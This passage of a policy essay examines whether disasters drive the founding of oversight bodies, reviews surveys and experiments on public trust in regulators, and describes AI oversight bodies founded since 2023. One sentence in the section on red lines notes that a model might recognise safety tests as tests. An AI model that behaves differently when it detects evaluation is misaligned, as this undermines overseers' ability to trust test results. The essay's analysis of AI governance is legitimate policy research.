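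This is a pattern in a handful of well-known cases, and nobody has tested it systematically. If it holds, an AI body that has published its warnings and a list of the powers it lacks will probably gain from a disaster. A body that had tested the model involved and raised no concerns would probably lose staff or independence, or be abolished. A successor would probably take over its work, as happened in finance and nuclear safety, but would have to earn acceptance again.

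### Disasters that built little

Governments founded the League of Nations in 1920, soon after the First World War had killed millions of people, to prevent another such war. Few of them doubted that one would endanger them all, yet they could not give the League the members or powers it needed. The American president, Woodrow Wilson, had done more than anyone to create it, but the US Senate refused to approve the treaty, so the world's most powerful economy never joined. Most important decisions needed unanimity. The League failed to stop Japan from seizing Manchuria in 1931 or Italy from conquering Ethiopia a few years later, and its members dissolved it in 1946. Some of its work lasted, and the International Labour Organization, which governments created alongside it, still exists.

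The atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 led to even less at first. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan for international control to a new United Nations commission. Under it, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority would have broad rights to inspect, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

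The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The commission approved the plan ten to none at the end of the year, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent. Both governments understood the danger, but the Americans did not want to lose their lead before they could trust the inspectors, and the Soviet government was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. Fearon argued that a party that expects its position to improve has a reason to wait. A frightening demonstration of the technology can strengthen that reason by showing how much power is at stake.

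Governments founded the IAEA eleven years later, though no new catastrophe had forced them to. President Eisenhower had proposed it in 1953. The agency's mandate was far weaker than the one in Baruch's plan, and it offered members help with nuclear power, which they wanted. Fear of nuclear war was part of the background, but in this field governments failed to agree on a strong institution after a disaster and then created a weak one in a calmer period.

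COVID-19 is the most recent example. Governments have recorded more than 7 million deaths, and Chatham House cites estimates of the true toll ranging from 19 million to 36 million. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency in January 2020. More than a year later, some two dozen national leaders called for a treaty on pandemics. Negotiators missed their May 2024 deadline and reached agreement only in 2025, more than five years after the declaration. They postponed an annex on how countries would share samples of dangerous viruses and the vaccines made from them, and countries could not sign the agreement until the annex was ready. Wilkinson and colleagues complain that the agreement's guidance on fair access to vaccines and on funding is missing or non-binding.

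Governments were a little faster to change an older set of rules, the International Health Regulations, which already bound almost every country to report outbreaks. They amended them in June 2024. The faster change supports the claim that existing channels help. But WHO had existed since 1948, so an established institution is not enough. Wilkinson and colleagues blame WHO's weak powers, disputes about the origin of the virus, and competition between governments for vaccines.

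DeLeo and colleagues add that the pandemic differed from the events that usually concentrate political attention because it developed over months in many places and experts had long expected something like it. An AI disaster could take this form too. If faulty AI systems caused damage gradually in many countries, and companies disputed the cause, governments might react more as they did to COVID-19 than as they did to Chernobyl.

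### How often disasters change policy

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible and harmful event that moves an issue up the political agenda. John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland later made it precise enough to study. By his definition, the event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, the damage falls mainly on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn about it at almost the same time. Birkland speaks of "potential" focusing events because, as he explains in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019), nobody can know how much influence an event will have, if any, until its effects appear.

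Nobody has a general figure for how often such events change policy, but several studies have looked at particular fields. The broadest, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), covers natural hazards such as floods, storms and earthquakes in 85 countries. It measured whether the hazards of 2007–2011 were more frequent or more harmful than each country's long-term average, and whether the country's policies for reducing disaster risk improved in 2011–2015, using a five-point scale for each of 22 activities.

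About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement, but those that had suffered more did not improve more and, if anything, improved slightly less. Chile and Japan both had economic losses far above their usual level. Chile's score rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest rise in the data, while Japan's did not change, even though the period included the tsunami that caused the Fukushima accident.

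Governments gave themselves these scores, which cover national disaster planning in general and would barely reflect a reform such as Japan's new nuclear regulator. The study also tests whether worse years lead to better policy on average, so a few exceptional events could still have large effects. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that disasters reliably produce reform.

Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide*, found a more mixed picture among city governments. The number of deaths made little difference to what cities did afterwards. Larger economic losses led to more precautions against the same kind of hazard, but only in countries with stable politics and officials chosen on merit. Where disasters were more frequent, cities took fewer precautions against other kinds of hazard. Horowitz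 similarly observed that drafters of constitutions tend to correct the most recent failure.

A disaster can also move policy in the opposite direction from what most people would expect. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) examined how American states responded to mass shootings. Legislatures considered 15 per cent more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting, according to Poliquin, whose figures cover more than 20,000 bills between 1990 and 2014. But the shootings had no significant effect on the number of laws that tightened gun rules. The response depended on which party was in power. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws that loosened gun rules doubled.

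In *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024) traced Swiss flood policy from 1848 to 2020. They concluded that a fundamental change of approach required both a large flood and a coalition that already favoured the change when the flood came. Attention in the press and in parliament mattered less. For AI, this implies that an organised group with a worked-out proposal may matter more than alarming press coverage, and that the group has to form before a crisis.

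### Why famous reforms mislead

Disasters often change nothing, yet many well-known institutions followed one, largely because of which cases people remember. An invented example, covering 1,000 years of policy history added up across many countries and fields, shows how large this distortion can be. A serious disaster happens in 100 of those years, and major reform follows 10 of the disasters. The other 900 years are quiet, and major reform happens in 18 of them.

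Disasters preceded only 10 of the 28 reforms, or 36 per cent. But reforms that follow disasters make better stories, so suppose historians write about nine of those 10 and only three of the 18 quiet ones. A reader of their books learns about 12 reforms, nine of which followed a disaster, and concludes that three-quarters of reforms need a disaster. Someone who expected the next disaster to bring reform would also be wrong nine times out of ten.

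In this example, reform is still five times as likely in a disaster year (10 per cent) as in a quiet one (2 per cent). Wilkinson and colleagues could therefore be right that a crisis makes reform more likely, but wrong to infer from famous cases that it is close to necessary. To estimate the real probabilities, a researcher would need a list of disasters compiled without looking at what followed, and a list of reforms that includes the unremarkable ones. The hazard studies have the first list, but nobody seems to have compiled both for the founding of oversight bodies.

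Definitions can hide the same problem. Glaus and colleagues call a shock a focusing event only when it sets off major policy change, so every focusing event changes policy by definition. They avoid a circular result because they also examined floods that changed nothing. A writer who uses their term but ignores those floods will overstate the effect of disasters on policy.

The claim that disasters expand existing institutions also rests on famous cases and deserves the same suspicion. The histories of the IAEA and the FDA show that an institution can exist for decades with limited powers and gain more after a shock. Disasters may therefore matter more for gaining binding powers than for founding an institution, although the ozone regime gained binding limits without much public alarm.

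### Reforms that miss the cause

A new law after a disaster does not prove that anyone has learned from it. DeLeo and colleagues note that many such laws only give more money to existing programmes, without any assessment of whether they work. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* describes the same pattern in the American record on natural hazards. Between 1988 and the middle of 1996, the main federal grant programme for reducing future damage spent less than 2 per cent of what the government spent on general disaster relief. Voters see relief and are grateful for it, but they rarely notice when damage has been prevented.

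The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) tried to correct this in 1997 with Project Impact, which helped towns prepare for disasters. In 2001 an earthquake near Seattle, which had taken part in the project, did relatively little damage, and supporters credited the project. The Bush administration ended it that year, calling it ineffective, and an attempt in Congress to restore $25 million of funding failed. Birkland thinks the project was easy to end because it was one FEMA director's initiative, with no law behind it and few local defenders. The American committee on DNA research had the same weakness.

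A disaster in one field can also damage an institution in another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress moved FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security. A study summarised on Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* page found that the new focus on security did much to weaken the government's ability to manage natural disasters, as Hurricane Katrina showed in 2005. A government might make the same mistake after an AI-assisted cyberattack by moving its AI testers into a security agency, where they might get a larger budget but lose the time and expertise to study risks unrelated to hacking.

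### Preparing treaties, red lines and crisis powers

Simon Chesterman, a law professor, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, both took part in the UN's advisory body on AI and reject the idea of planning around a crisis. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), they call for willing countries to start an international AI agency now, without letting the United States and China delay it. The agency would collect evidence, support common testing standards and help governments build expertise, but it would not license every model. They argue that guardrails almost always cost less before a disaster than repairs do afterwards. That may be true, but it does not answer the argument about deadlock, because governments often fail to adopt protections even when they are cheap.

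The two positions overlap. Like the IAEA before Chernobyl, the agency that Chesterman and Hall describe would do useful work but have few powers. Wilkinson and colleagues also want institutions in place before a crisis, and much of their paper is about how to prepare them. The two positions differ mainly on whether governments will accept binding international rules before something goes wrong.

The Chatham House recommendations include draft treaties that governments could adopt quickly in an emergency. The paper's example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, an agreement to cut the use of certain refrigerants, for which an American-led draft had been ready for years. The amendment illustrates patience well, but it is a poor example for crises because no disaster prompted it and it amended a treaty that every country had already joined. The accident guidelines that the IAEA published before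 Chernobyl are a better precedent.

Those guidelines dealt with warnings and help, which most governments could accept once they were frightened. Wilkinson and colleagues advise drafters to settle the main obligations now and leave difficult questions about enforcement, cost and sovereignty for later. But the Baruch Plan failed over enforcement and sovereignty, and the pandemic negotiators were still arguing over who would get the vaccines when they had settled everything else. A ready-made text would probably save months of negotiation over reporting AI incidents and sharing test results. It would help much less with a rule that stopped one country's companies from releasing a model while their rivals carried on.

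The text available after a crisis may also be the wrong one. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the September 11 attacks. Birkland points out that the political right had wanted many of its provisions for years, and that the commission to investigate the attacks was set up more than a year after they happened. After an AI disaster, a security ministry or a large AI company may also have a draft ready. Reformers could reduce this danger by publishing their own text early and getting rival parties to argue over it, so that legislators do not first see it in an emergency.

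The paper also recommends agreed red lines, meaning levels or types of AI risk that governments declare unacceptable in advance. Crossing one would trigger a planned response, such as an international warning that a model can help design biological weapons. Bank regulation has worked similarly since the financial crisis. Regulators score the largest banks, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital.

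A bank's score comes mostly from figures in its accounts. An AI red line would depend on tests that the company might dispute, and that the model might have recognised as tests. Governments would therefore have to agree on the line, on who decides whether a model has crossed it, and on what evidence. They should also expect the first disaster to be one that is not on the list. A red line for biological weapons would not help if an AI system froze payments between banks.

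The third proposal is to give national AI institutes formal duties in a crisis, with more money and staff placed close to political leaders. Britain's experience with WannaCry supports this, since its technical agency already existed and could lead the response. But the institutes depend on companies for access to unreleased models, and that access is often voluntary. A company may share less with testers who can also shut it down. It might help to have the institute report its findings and a minister or another regulator order any shutdown.

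Wilkinson and colleagues want the emergency powers to start automatically when events meet conditions defined in law. Officials could then quickly demand data from companies and temporarily restrict their operations. They recommend public scrutiny, limits set by judges and strict transparency, and say the aim is not to escape democratic accountability. They do not specify who confirms that the conditions have been met, how long the powers last or who can end them.

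Whether the powers are safe depends on these details. A government that can switch off AI services in an emergency could use that power against a company it dislikes or, before an election, to silence critics who depend on those services. An AI institute that took part in such an abuse could lose the trust of both the public and the companies, even if its technical advice had been sound. Temporary powers also tend to outlast their original deadlines. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

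If checks took weeks, an emergency order would come too late, because an attack like WannaCry can spread around the world in a day. The law could instead allow a short order first and require the review afterwards. For example, a minister could suspend a model for 72 hours after publishing the institute's findings, and only a court could extend the suspension. The legislature would have to vote to keep the wider emergency powers in force after a month, and the company could claim compensation if the order had no reasonable basis.

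## What surveys and experiments show about public acceptance

A body that works well before any disaster has trouble earning performance legitimacy. If an AI institute finds a dangerous flaw and the company fixes it before release, the public sees only an ordinary product launch. People can much more easily credit an agency that sends money and rescue teams after a flood.

### Whether voters reward prevention

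Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that US voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness included flood defences and emergency planning. They matched federal spending and disaster damage in nearly all of the 3,141 US counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself at other elections and removed the national swing, so a county that always floods, or always votes Republican, does not distort the result.

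When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet preparedness spending was excellent value. Healy and Malhotra estimate that raising it by 1 per cent, or about $6.7 million, prevented about $49.4 million of damage over the next four-year term, which is $7.37 per dollar spent. The benefits continue in later terms, but each term counts for about two-thirds as much as the one before, because projects wear out and the money could have earned interest elsewhere. The total is about $15 per dollar, though the published figures are compatible with anything from about $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average, and the next project might be worth less than those the government had already chosen. Still, from 1985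 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

But voters rewarded relief only when the money was paid directly to individuals. Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. Delay does not seem to explain why voters failed to reward preparedness, since they also ignored projects that began and ended within one presidential term. An AI testing body would not pay individuals directly, so on this evidence voters would be unlikely to reward it even if it showed results quickly.

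In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) object that election results cannot reveal what voters want if voters never learn what the government spent. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and explained the difference between prevention and relief. Asked which should take priority, 69 per cent picked prevention and 20 per cent relief. Respondents also rated hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as spending more on relief.

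Thirty per cent of respondents brought up prevention in their own words before the survey explained it, nearly as many as mentioned relief. The explanation may encourage people to approve of prevention, but it could not have prompted these answers. A second survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less prominent, gave similar results. Voters have also approved spending on prevention. Gilens and colleagues found 11 state referendums devoted to disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022, and 82 per cent passed, compared with 75 per cent of similar referendums on all subjects. With so few cases the difference means little, but prevention was clearly not unpopular.

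The two studies are compatible if voters value prevention but seldom hear about it. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of another study, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. Legislators who believe this have little reason to publicise prevention, which may give voters even less chance to reward it.

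Living through a disaster did not make people more supportive of prevention, either in the survey by Gilens and colleagues or in an earlier one they cite. This is a reason to doubt that an AI disaster alone would lead the public to value careful testing. An oversight body could try to make its work visible before a disaster by publishing an account of each serious flaw it finds, once the company has fixed it. Companies might dislike the publicity, and nobody has tested whether publishing these accounts would win public support.

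### Fair procedures and good results

A body with few visible results may still gain acceptance if people think it makes decisions fairly. The psychologist Tom Tyler made the best-known case for this in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about their dealings with the police and courts, and about half of them again a year later. People who felt that officials had treated them fairly were more likely to see the authorities as legitimate, even when the decision had gone against them. Fair treatment meant letting people explain their side, deciding neutrally and showing respect. People who saw the authorities as legitimate also reported breaking the law less.

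Tyler relied on people's accounts of their own behaviour, and law-abiding people may remember the police more kindly. Later field experiments tested the idea by having officers follow a fairness script at randomly chosen traffic stops. In Queensland, Australia, drivers who heard the script thought better of the police. A similar trial in Scotland did not raise trust. Fair procedure probably helps, but a script alone does not guarantee it.

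Fair procedure for an AI oversight body would include showing a company the evidence against its model and hearing its reply before announcing a delay. But Tyler studied individuals, and a company with billions at stake may care more about the delay than about how it was treated.

Most people have no direct dealings with international organisations, so their opinions depend on what they hear. In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) tested what kind of information matters. In late 2016 they surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some respondents first read a short favourable statement about an organisation, for instance that the United Nations holds its meetings on military conflicts in public. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the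 organisation from 0 to 10.

There were six kinds of statement, three about procedure and three about performance. All six raised confidence by a statistically clear amount.

| Subject of the statement | Type | Rise in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on democracy within countries | Performance | 0.528 |
| Efficient decision-making | Procedure | 0.460 |
| Open decision-making | Procedure | 0.425 |
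| Equal sharing of benefits | Performance | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | Performance | 0.368 |
| Equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.256 |

The average rise was 0.38 points for procedure and 0.43 for performance, so neither clearly matters more. This is encouraging for a body founded before a crisis, because it can meet in public and work efficiently from its first year, before it has solved any problem. The results also fit Scharpf's view that an institution strong in one kind of legitimacy still needs the other.

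The effects were modest and varied by field. Almost every statement raised confidence in the International Monetary Fund. For the UN's work on military conflict, only the statements about democracy and openness had a clear effect, and for its work on climate change, no statement did. Each field had only some of the experiment's responses, so some real effects may have gone undetected, but founders cannot assume that what works for one organisation will work for theirs.

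Dellmuth and colleagues think their experiment understates the real effects, because outside a survey people hear about an organisation's qualities repeatedly. But it could also overstate them, because people also hear from the organisation's critics. In addition, the control group read nothing, so part of the rise may come from reading anything pleasant about an organisation.

### The gap between citizens and elites

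Leading figures tend to have more confidence in international organisations than the general public does. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers put matching questions to the public and to 599 leading figures in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. The questions covered six organisations, including the UN, the World Health Organization and the International Monetary Fund. On a scale from 0 to 3, average confidence was 1.8 among leading figures and 1.4 among the public.

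Elites had more confidence than citizens in all six organisations, and this gap appeared in every country except the Philippines. It was widest for senior officials (0.6) and narrowest for leaders of civil society groups (0.2). Differences in trust in domestic institutions explained much of the gap. Elites also had more confidence than citizens in their own national governments, by a similar margin. The elite sample was not representative, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

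The founders of AI bodies are mostly officials, researchers and executives, who are likely to overestimate public confidence in the kind of body they are designing. The people they consult may make the same mistake. Civil society leaders were closest to the public in this survey, which is another reason to include organised groups in the drafting.

### Which AI rules people prefer

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran the largest recent experiment on AI regulation, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents repeatedly chose between two invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either government or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.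 The survey combined these features at random, so the choices show how much each feature matters.

Safety mattered most to respondents, who chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They also preferred government to firms, and international rules to national ones, but these differences were about a quarter as large.

Preferences differed between countries in ways that the averages do not show and that matter for an international body. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. Support for international oversight was therefore weakest in the two countries whose participation would matter most. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms to rules written by government,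 while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference between the two.

Elite respondents, those with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs, cared less than others about putting safety before innovation, but they preferred government over firms more strongly. If such people design an AI oversight body by their own preferences, it may tolerate more risk than the public wants.

Neither trust in government nor political ideology predicted whether someone thought AI needed regulation. A person can distrust the government and still want rules, so strong poll support for regulation is not evidence that people will accept a particular regulator.

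### Support for rules and trust in regulators

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an American poll, covers safety standards and trust in the leaders of AI companies. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers how much regulation people want and whom they trust to carry it out. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey of American voters. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) summarises an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, and The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) covers a Pew survey of 5,119 people.

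| Source | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development | 86 per cent in favour |
| MediaPost | Regulation by a bipartisan government agency | 74 per cent of voters in favour |
| Navigator Research | Amount of AI regulation | 66 per cent want more, 12 per cent want less |
| The Next Web | Confidence that the US government can regulate AI effectively | 67 per cent have little or none |
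| Quinnipiac University Poll | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74 per cent have little or none |
| Labow | Which party would handle AI better | 39 per cent trust neither |

Large majorities want rules for AI but doubt the people who would write or follow them. Both views differ by party. In the poll by Navigator Research, 74 per cent of Democrats wanted more regulation, compared with 61 per cent of Republicans. But when Pew asked in 2025, with a Republican president in office, only 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. Many respondents were probably judging the president rather than any agency. If so, the gap in trust could reverse at the next election.

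The public seems more willing to trust independent experts to regulate AI than a federal agency or AI companies. Navigator Research asked people to pick the three entities they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry were chosen by 48 per cent, a new federal agency by 33 per cent, and AI companies and an international organisation by 21 per cent each, while 17 per cent trusted none of those listed. Respondents chose from a fixed list, so these figures are not comparable with Pew's ratings of confidence.

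A real oversight institution may also prove less popular than the "independent experts" in these polls. The phrase doesn't name anyone, so respondents could imagine experts they liked. A real institution has a director appointed by a minister and a budget approved by a legislature, and it will soon make mistakes. Its staff may have worked for the companies they test. The polls asked about broad categories, so they don't show how people would judge a body they knew by name.

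People in other countries have more trust in their governments to regulate AI. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 55 per cent of adults trusted their own country to do so, and the share reached 89 per cent in India (Pew Research Center, 2025). Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. An international body that appeared to belong to the United States or China, the leading AI powers, would start at a disadvantage almost everywhere else.

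CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89 per cent of people in a British poll supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers. The poll was by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that favours stronger regulation. Say (2025) describes an earlier survey of 3,513 people, in which 72 per cent said they would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62 per cent in 2022. Both results concern a regulator or laws that people would like to have, so they are poor evidence of how much the public trusts the AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department and cannot block the release of an AI model.

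*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a study of the beliefs behind regulatory preferences, reviews earlier research and concludes that the public knows little about existing efforts such as the EU's AI Act. Some people support legal limits in principle but think the current ones are too weak or too strict. An oversight body can therefore lose supporters of regulation once they learn what it does, whether they find it too weak or too strict.

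### Whether news of AI incidents changes opinion

Nobody seems to have published the ideal experiment, which would show some people a report of a real AI incident and others an unrelated story, then ask both groups about rules and about a named regulator. *Understanding support for AI regulation* reviews research suggesting that support tends to rise when people learn of specific risks, such as misuse in surveillance, but learning about a risk is different from reading about an actual incident.

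Polls repeated during 2026 offer weaker evidence. In December 2025, 7 per cent of Americans put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. Navigator Research recorded 11 per cent in August, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in October. The share wanting more regulation rose more slowly, by six points between December and October. A Quinnipiac University poll in September found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March, although warnings about rogue AI agents had been in the news.

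The public's attention apparently changed much more than its opinions. People who already wanted regulation may have come to think it more urgent. News of incidents, worries about jobs, an election campaign or warnings from the leaders of AI companies could each have caused this, and polls like these can't show which did.

An incident could also raise support for strict rules while lowering trust in an institute that had tested and approved the system. A single question about "support for AI regulation" would not measure that loss of trust, which matters more to the institute's survival.

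### Public deliberations on AI

Opinion polls mostly record quick answers from people who have thought little about the subject. Deliberations give a smaller group time, information and a chance to argue. Three early deliberations differed in who took part and how much influence they had.

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants proposed 1,127 statements online and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the statements that won broad agreement, and later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to those it used for its commercial models. The public's suggestions thus had a small effect, but Anthropic decided how to use them, and the participants were setting rules for a product rather than for the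 company.

Meta held a larger forum the same year with researchers at Stanford University. The 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, read briefing material, discussed in small online groups how chatbots should behave, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after. Meta was not required to follow their conclusions.

Belgium came closest to a deliberation on public policy. In early 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the EU, it invited 60 randomly selected residents to spend three weekends discussing AI. They presented their recommendations to the government that spring. By then EU negotiators had settled the main terms of the AI Act, so the panel could influence only what came afterwards. Public participation in constitution-making has often had the same weakness.

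None of the three was designed to test whether taking part, or hearing that others had, makes people more willing to accept an AI regulator. Founders hoping to build acceptance through a deliberation could give it a specific, undecided question, such as when the body should publish test results, and promise a written reply to each recommendation. Even if a panel of 60 people makes a thoughtful proposal, it cannot defend the body in parliament years later.

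### What opinions predict when an institution is under attack

People sometimes vote as they told a pollster they would. Gilens and colleagues found a usable advance poll for one state referendum on disaster prevention, held in California in 2006. Among respondents with an opinion, 59.6 per cent said they would vote for the measure, and 64.3 per cent of voters did. But the poll was about a decision voters were about to make themselves, and cuts to an agency's budget are not put to a referendum.

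Whether supporters can protect an agency depends on how many would act. In a hypothetical electorate of 1,000 voters, 740 favour having an AI agency, and 370 of those normally vote for the governing party. If the party decides to close the agency and 3 per cent of the 370 care enough to switch parties, it loses 11 votes, which it could win back with a small tax cut. If 30 per cent care that much, it loses 111 and will probably reconsider. A poll beforehand would show 74 per cent support in both cases.

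American opinion on AI looks closer to the first case. AI has risen rapidly as an issue, but in October 2026 only 21 per cent of respondents put it among their top five, compared with 61 per cent for inflation and the cost of living. People can also want the government to deal with AI without wanting to save a particular agency. When Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, few voters had an opinion of it that a poll could have measured.

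Attacks can also change opinions. In the disaster survey, support for putting prevention first fell from 0.80 to 0.72 on a 0-to-1 scale when respondents had also read arguments for relief. Support was fairly sturdy, but the arguments came from a neutral questionnaire. A real attack on an AI body would probably come from a party leader whom many voters trust, and those voters might know nothing else about the body. The party divide over whether the United States can regulate AI suggests such a dispute could quickly become partisan.

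Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules matching public preferences are more likely to last. This is plausible, but they measured preferences at only one point in time and did not track whether any institution survived. Their respondents rated even the less popular kinds of regulation above the middle of the scale. People who would accept almost any sensible arrangement may not object much when a government replaces a strong body with a weak one.

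A more useful survey would name an existing body and describe a decision that goes against the respondent's interests, such as a six-month delay to an AI service they use at work. Respondents would then say whether the government should still respect the decision, and whether they would vote against a party that overruled it. Surveying the same people again after a politician had attacked the body would show how much of their support remained.

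## The AI oversight bodies founded since 2023

Most of the surveys asked about hypothetical regulators. Since 2023 governments have founded real oversight bodies, including two national testing institutes, a regulator with legal powers, a network of testing institutes and a scientific panel at the United Nations. None of these five followed a disaster that spurred governments to act. Their founders were reacting mainly to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the rapid progress that followed. ChatGPT put AI on the political agenda by showing that the technology worked, as the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, had done for IVF.

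### How governments founded them

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Ministers created it without legislation. Officials, technology investors and researchers shaped it, and several of its senior researchers had worked for the companies whose models it would test. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, says it has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. Its testing team is the biggest of any government-backed AI body, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million,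 according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). But the institute cannot compel a company to hand over, change or delay a model.

The US Commerce Department announced its own AI Safety Institute in the week of the Bletchley summit, just after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. The department gave the institute no power to compel companies either. More than 200 companies, universities and other groups later joined a consortium to advise on testing methods. Congress provided up to $10 million for 2024, and that August OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute early access to their models. In June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

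The EU AI Office is the only one of the five that can punish a company. The European Commission created it by a decision in January 2024. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force that August, made it responsible for supervising general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to demand documents, test models, restrict or recall them, and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Office has more than 125 staff and reportedly started with €46.5 million. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to a code of practice that shows model makers how to comply. Rost notes complaints that companies had better access to the drafting than civil society groups did. Meta refused to sign the finished code.

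Governments meeting in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to link their institutes, and the resulting network first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were the EU and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya. Their officials set it up by joint statement, without a treaty, and gave it no budget or secretariat of its own. It can compare methods and organise joint tests, but Rost writes that it has weakened since the United States withdrew from joint testing. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

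The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Both ideas came from the UN advisory body in which Chesterman and Hall took part, and Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations between governments over the details. The panel's 40 experts serve for three years and write an annual summary of the evidence on non-military AI, which should inform policy without prescribing it. At the Dialogue, governments and others discuss AI policy. The founding resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. UN staff support both the panel and the Dialogue, and neither can make binding decisions.

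### What the five bodies have and lack

Research on older institutions points to six features that may help an oversight body last.

| Feature | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office | Network of institutes | UN panel and Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded by statute | No, by ministers | No, by the Commerce Department | By Commission decision, then named in the AI Act | No, by joint statement | No treaty, but a UN resolution |
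| Permanent staff | Over 100 technical staff | A small team within NIST | More than 125 | None of its own | UN support staff |
| Agreement among rivals | Both main parties have kept it, without a founding vote | Both parties' administrations have kept it, without a founding vote | Cross-party majority for the Act | Mostly friendly governments, without China | Unanimous founding, later US opposition |
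| Way to amend the mandate | Ministers decide | Commerce secretary decides | New legislation, with some technical updates by the Commission | Members agree | New UN resolution |
| Independent review | Parliamentary committees, on no fixed schedule | Congressional oversight, on no fixed schedule | EU courts, and evaluations required by the Act | None | UN members review the wider agreement behind it |
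| Survival of a change of government | Yes, in 2024 | Yes, in 2025, with a new name and mandate | No hostile majority so far | Weaker since the US change in 2025 | Too new to tell |

Of these bodies, the EU AI Office has the best prospects for durable legitimacy. The European Parliament passed the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, with support from centre-left and centre-right parties, so most of the groups likely to hold power in Brussels have voted for it. A future Commission that wanted to abolish the Office's functions would need both the Parliament and the member states to change the law. The Commission could still deprive the Office of staff, as the US Congress did to the Office of Technology Assessment.

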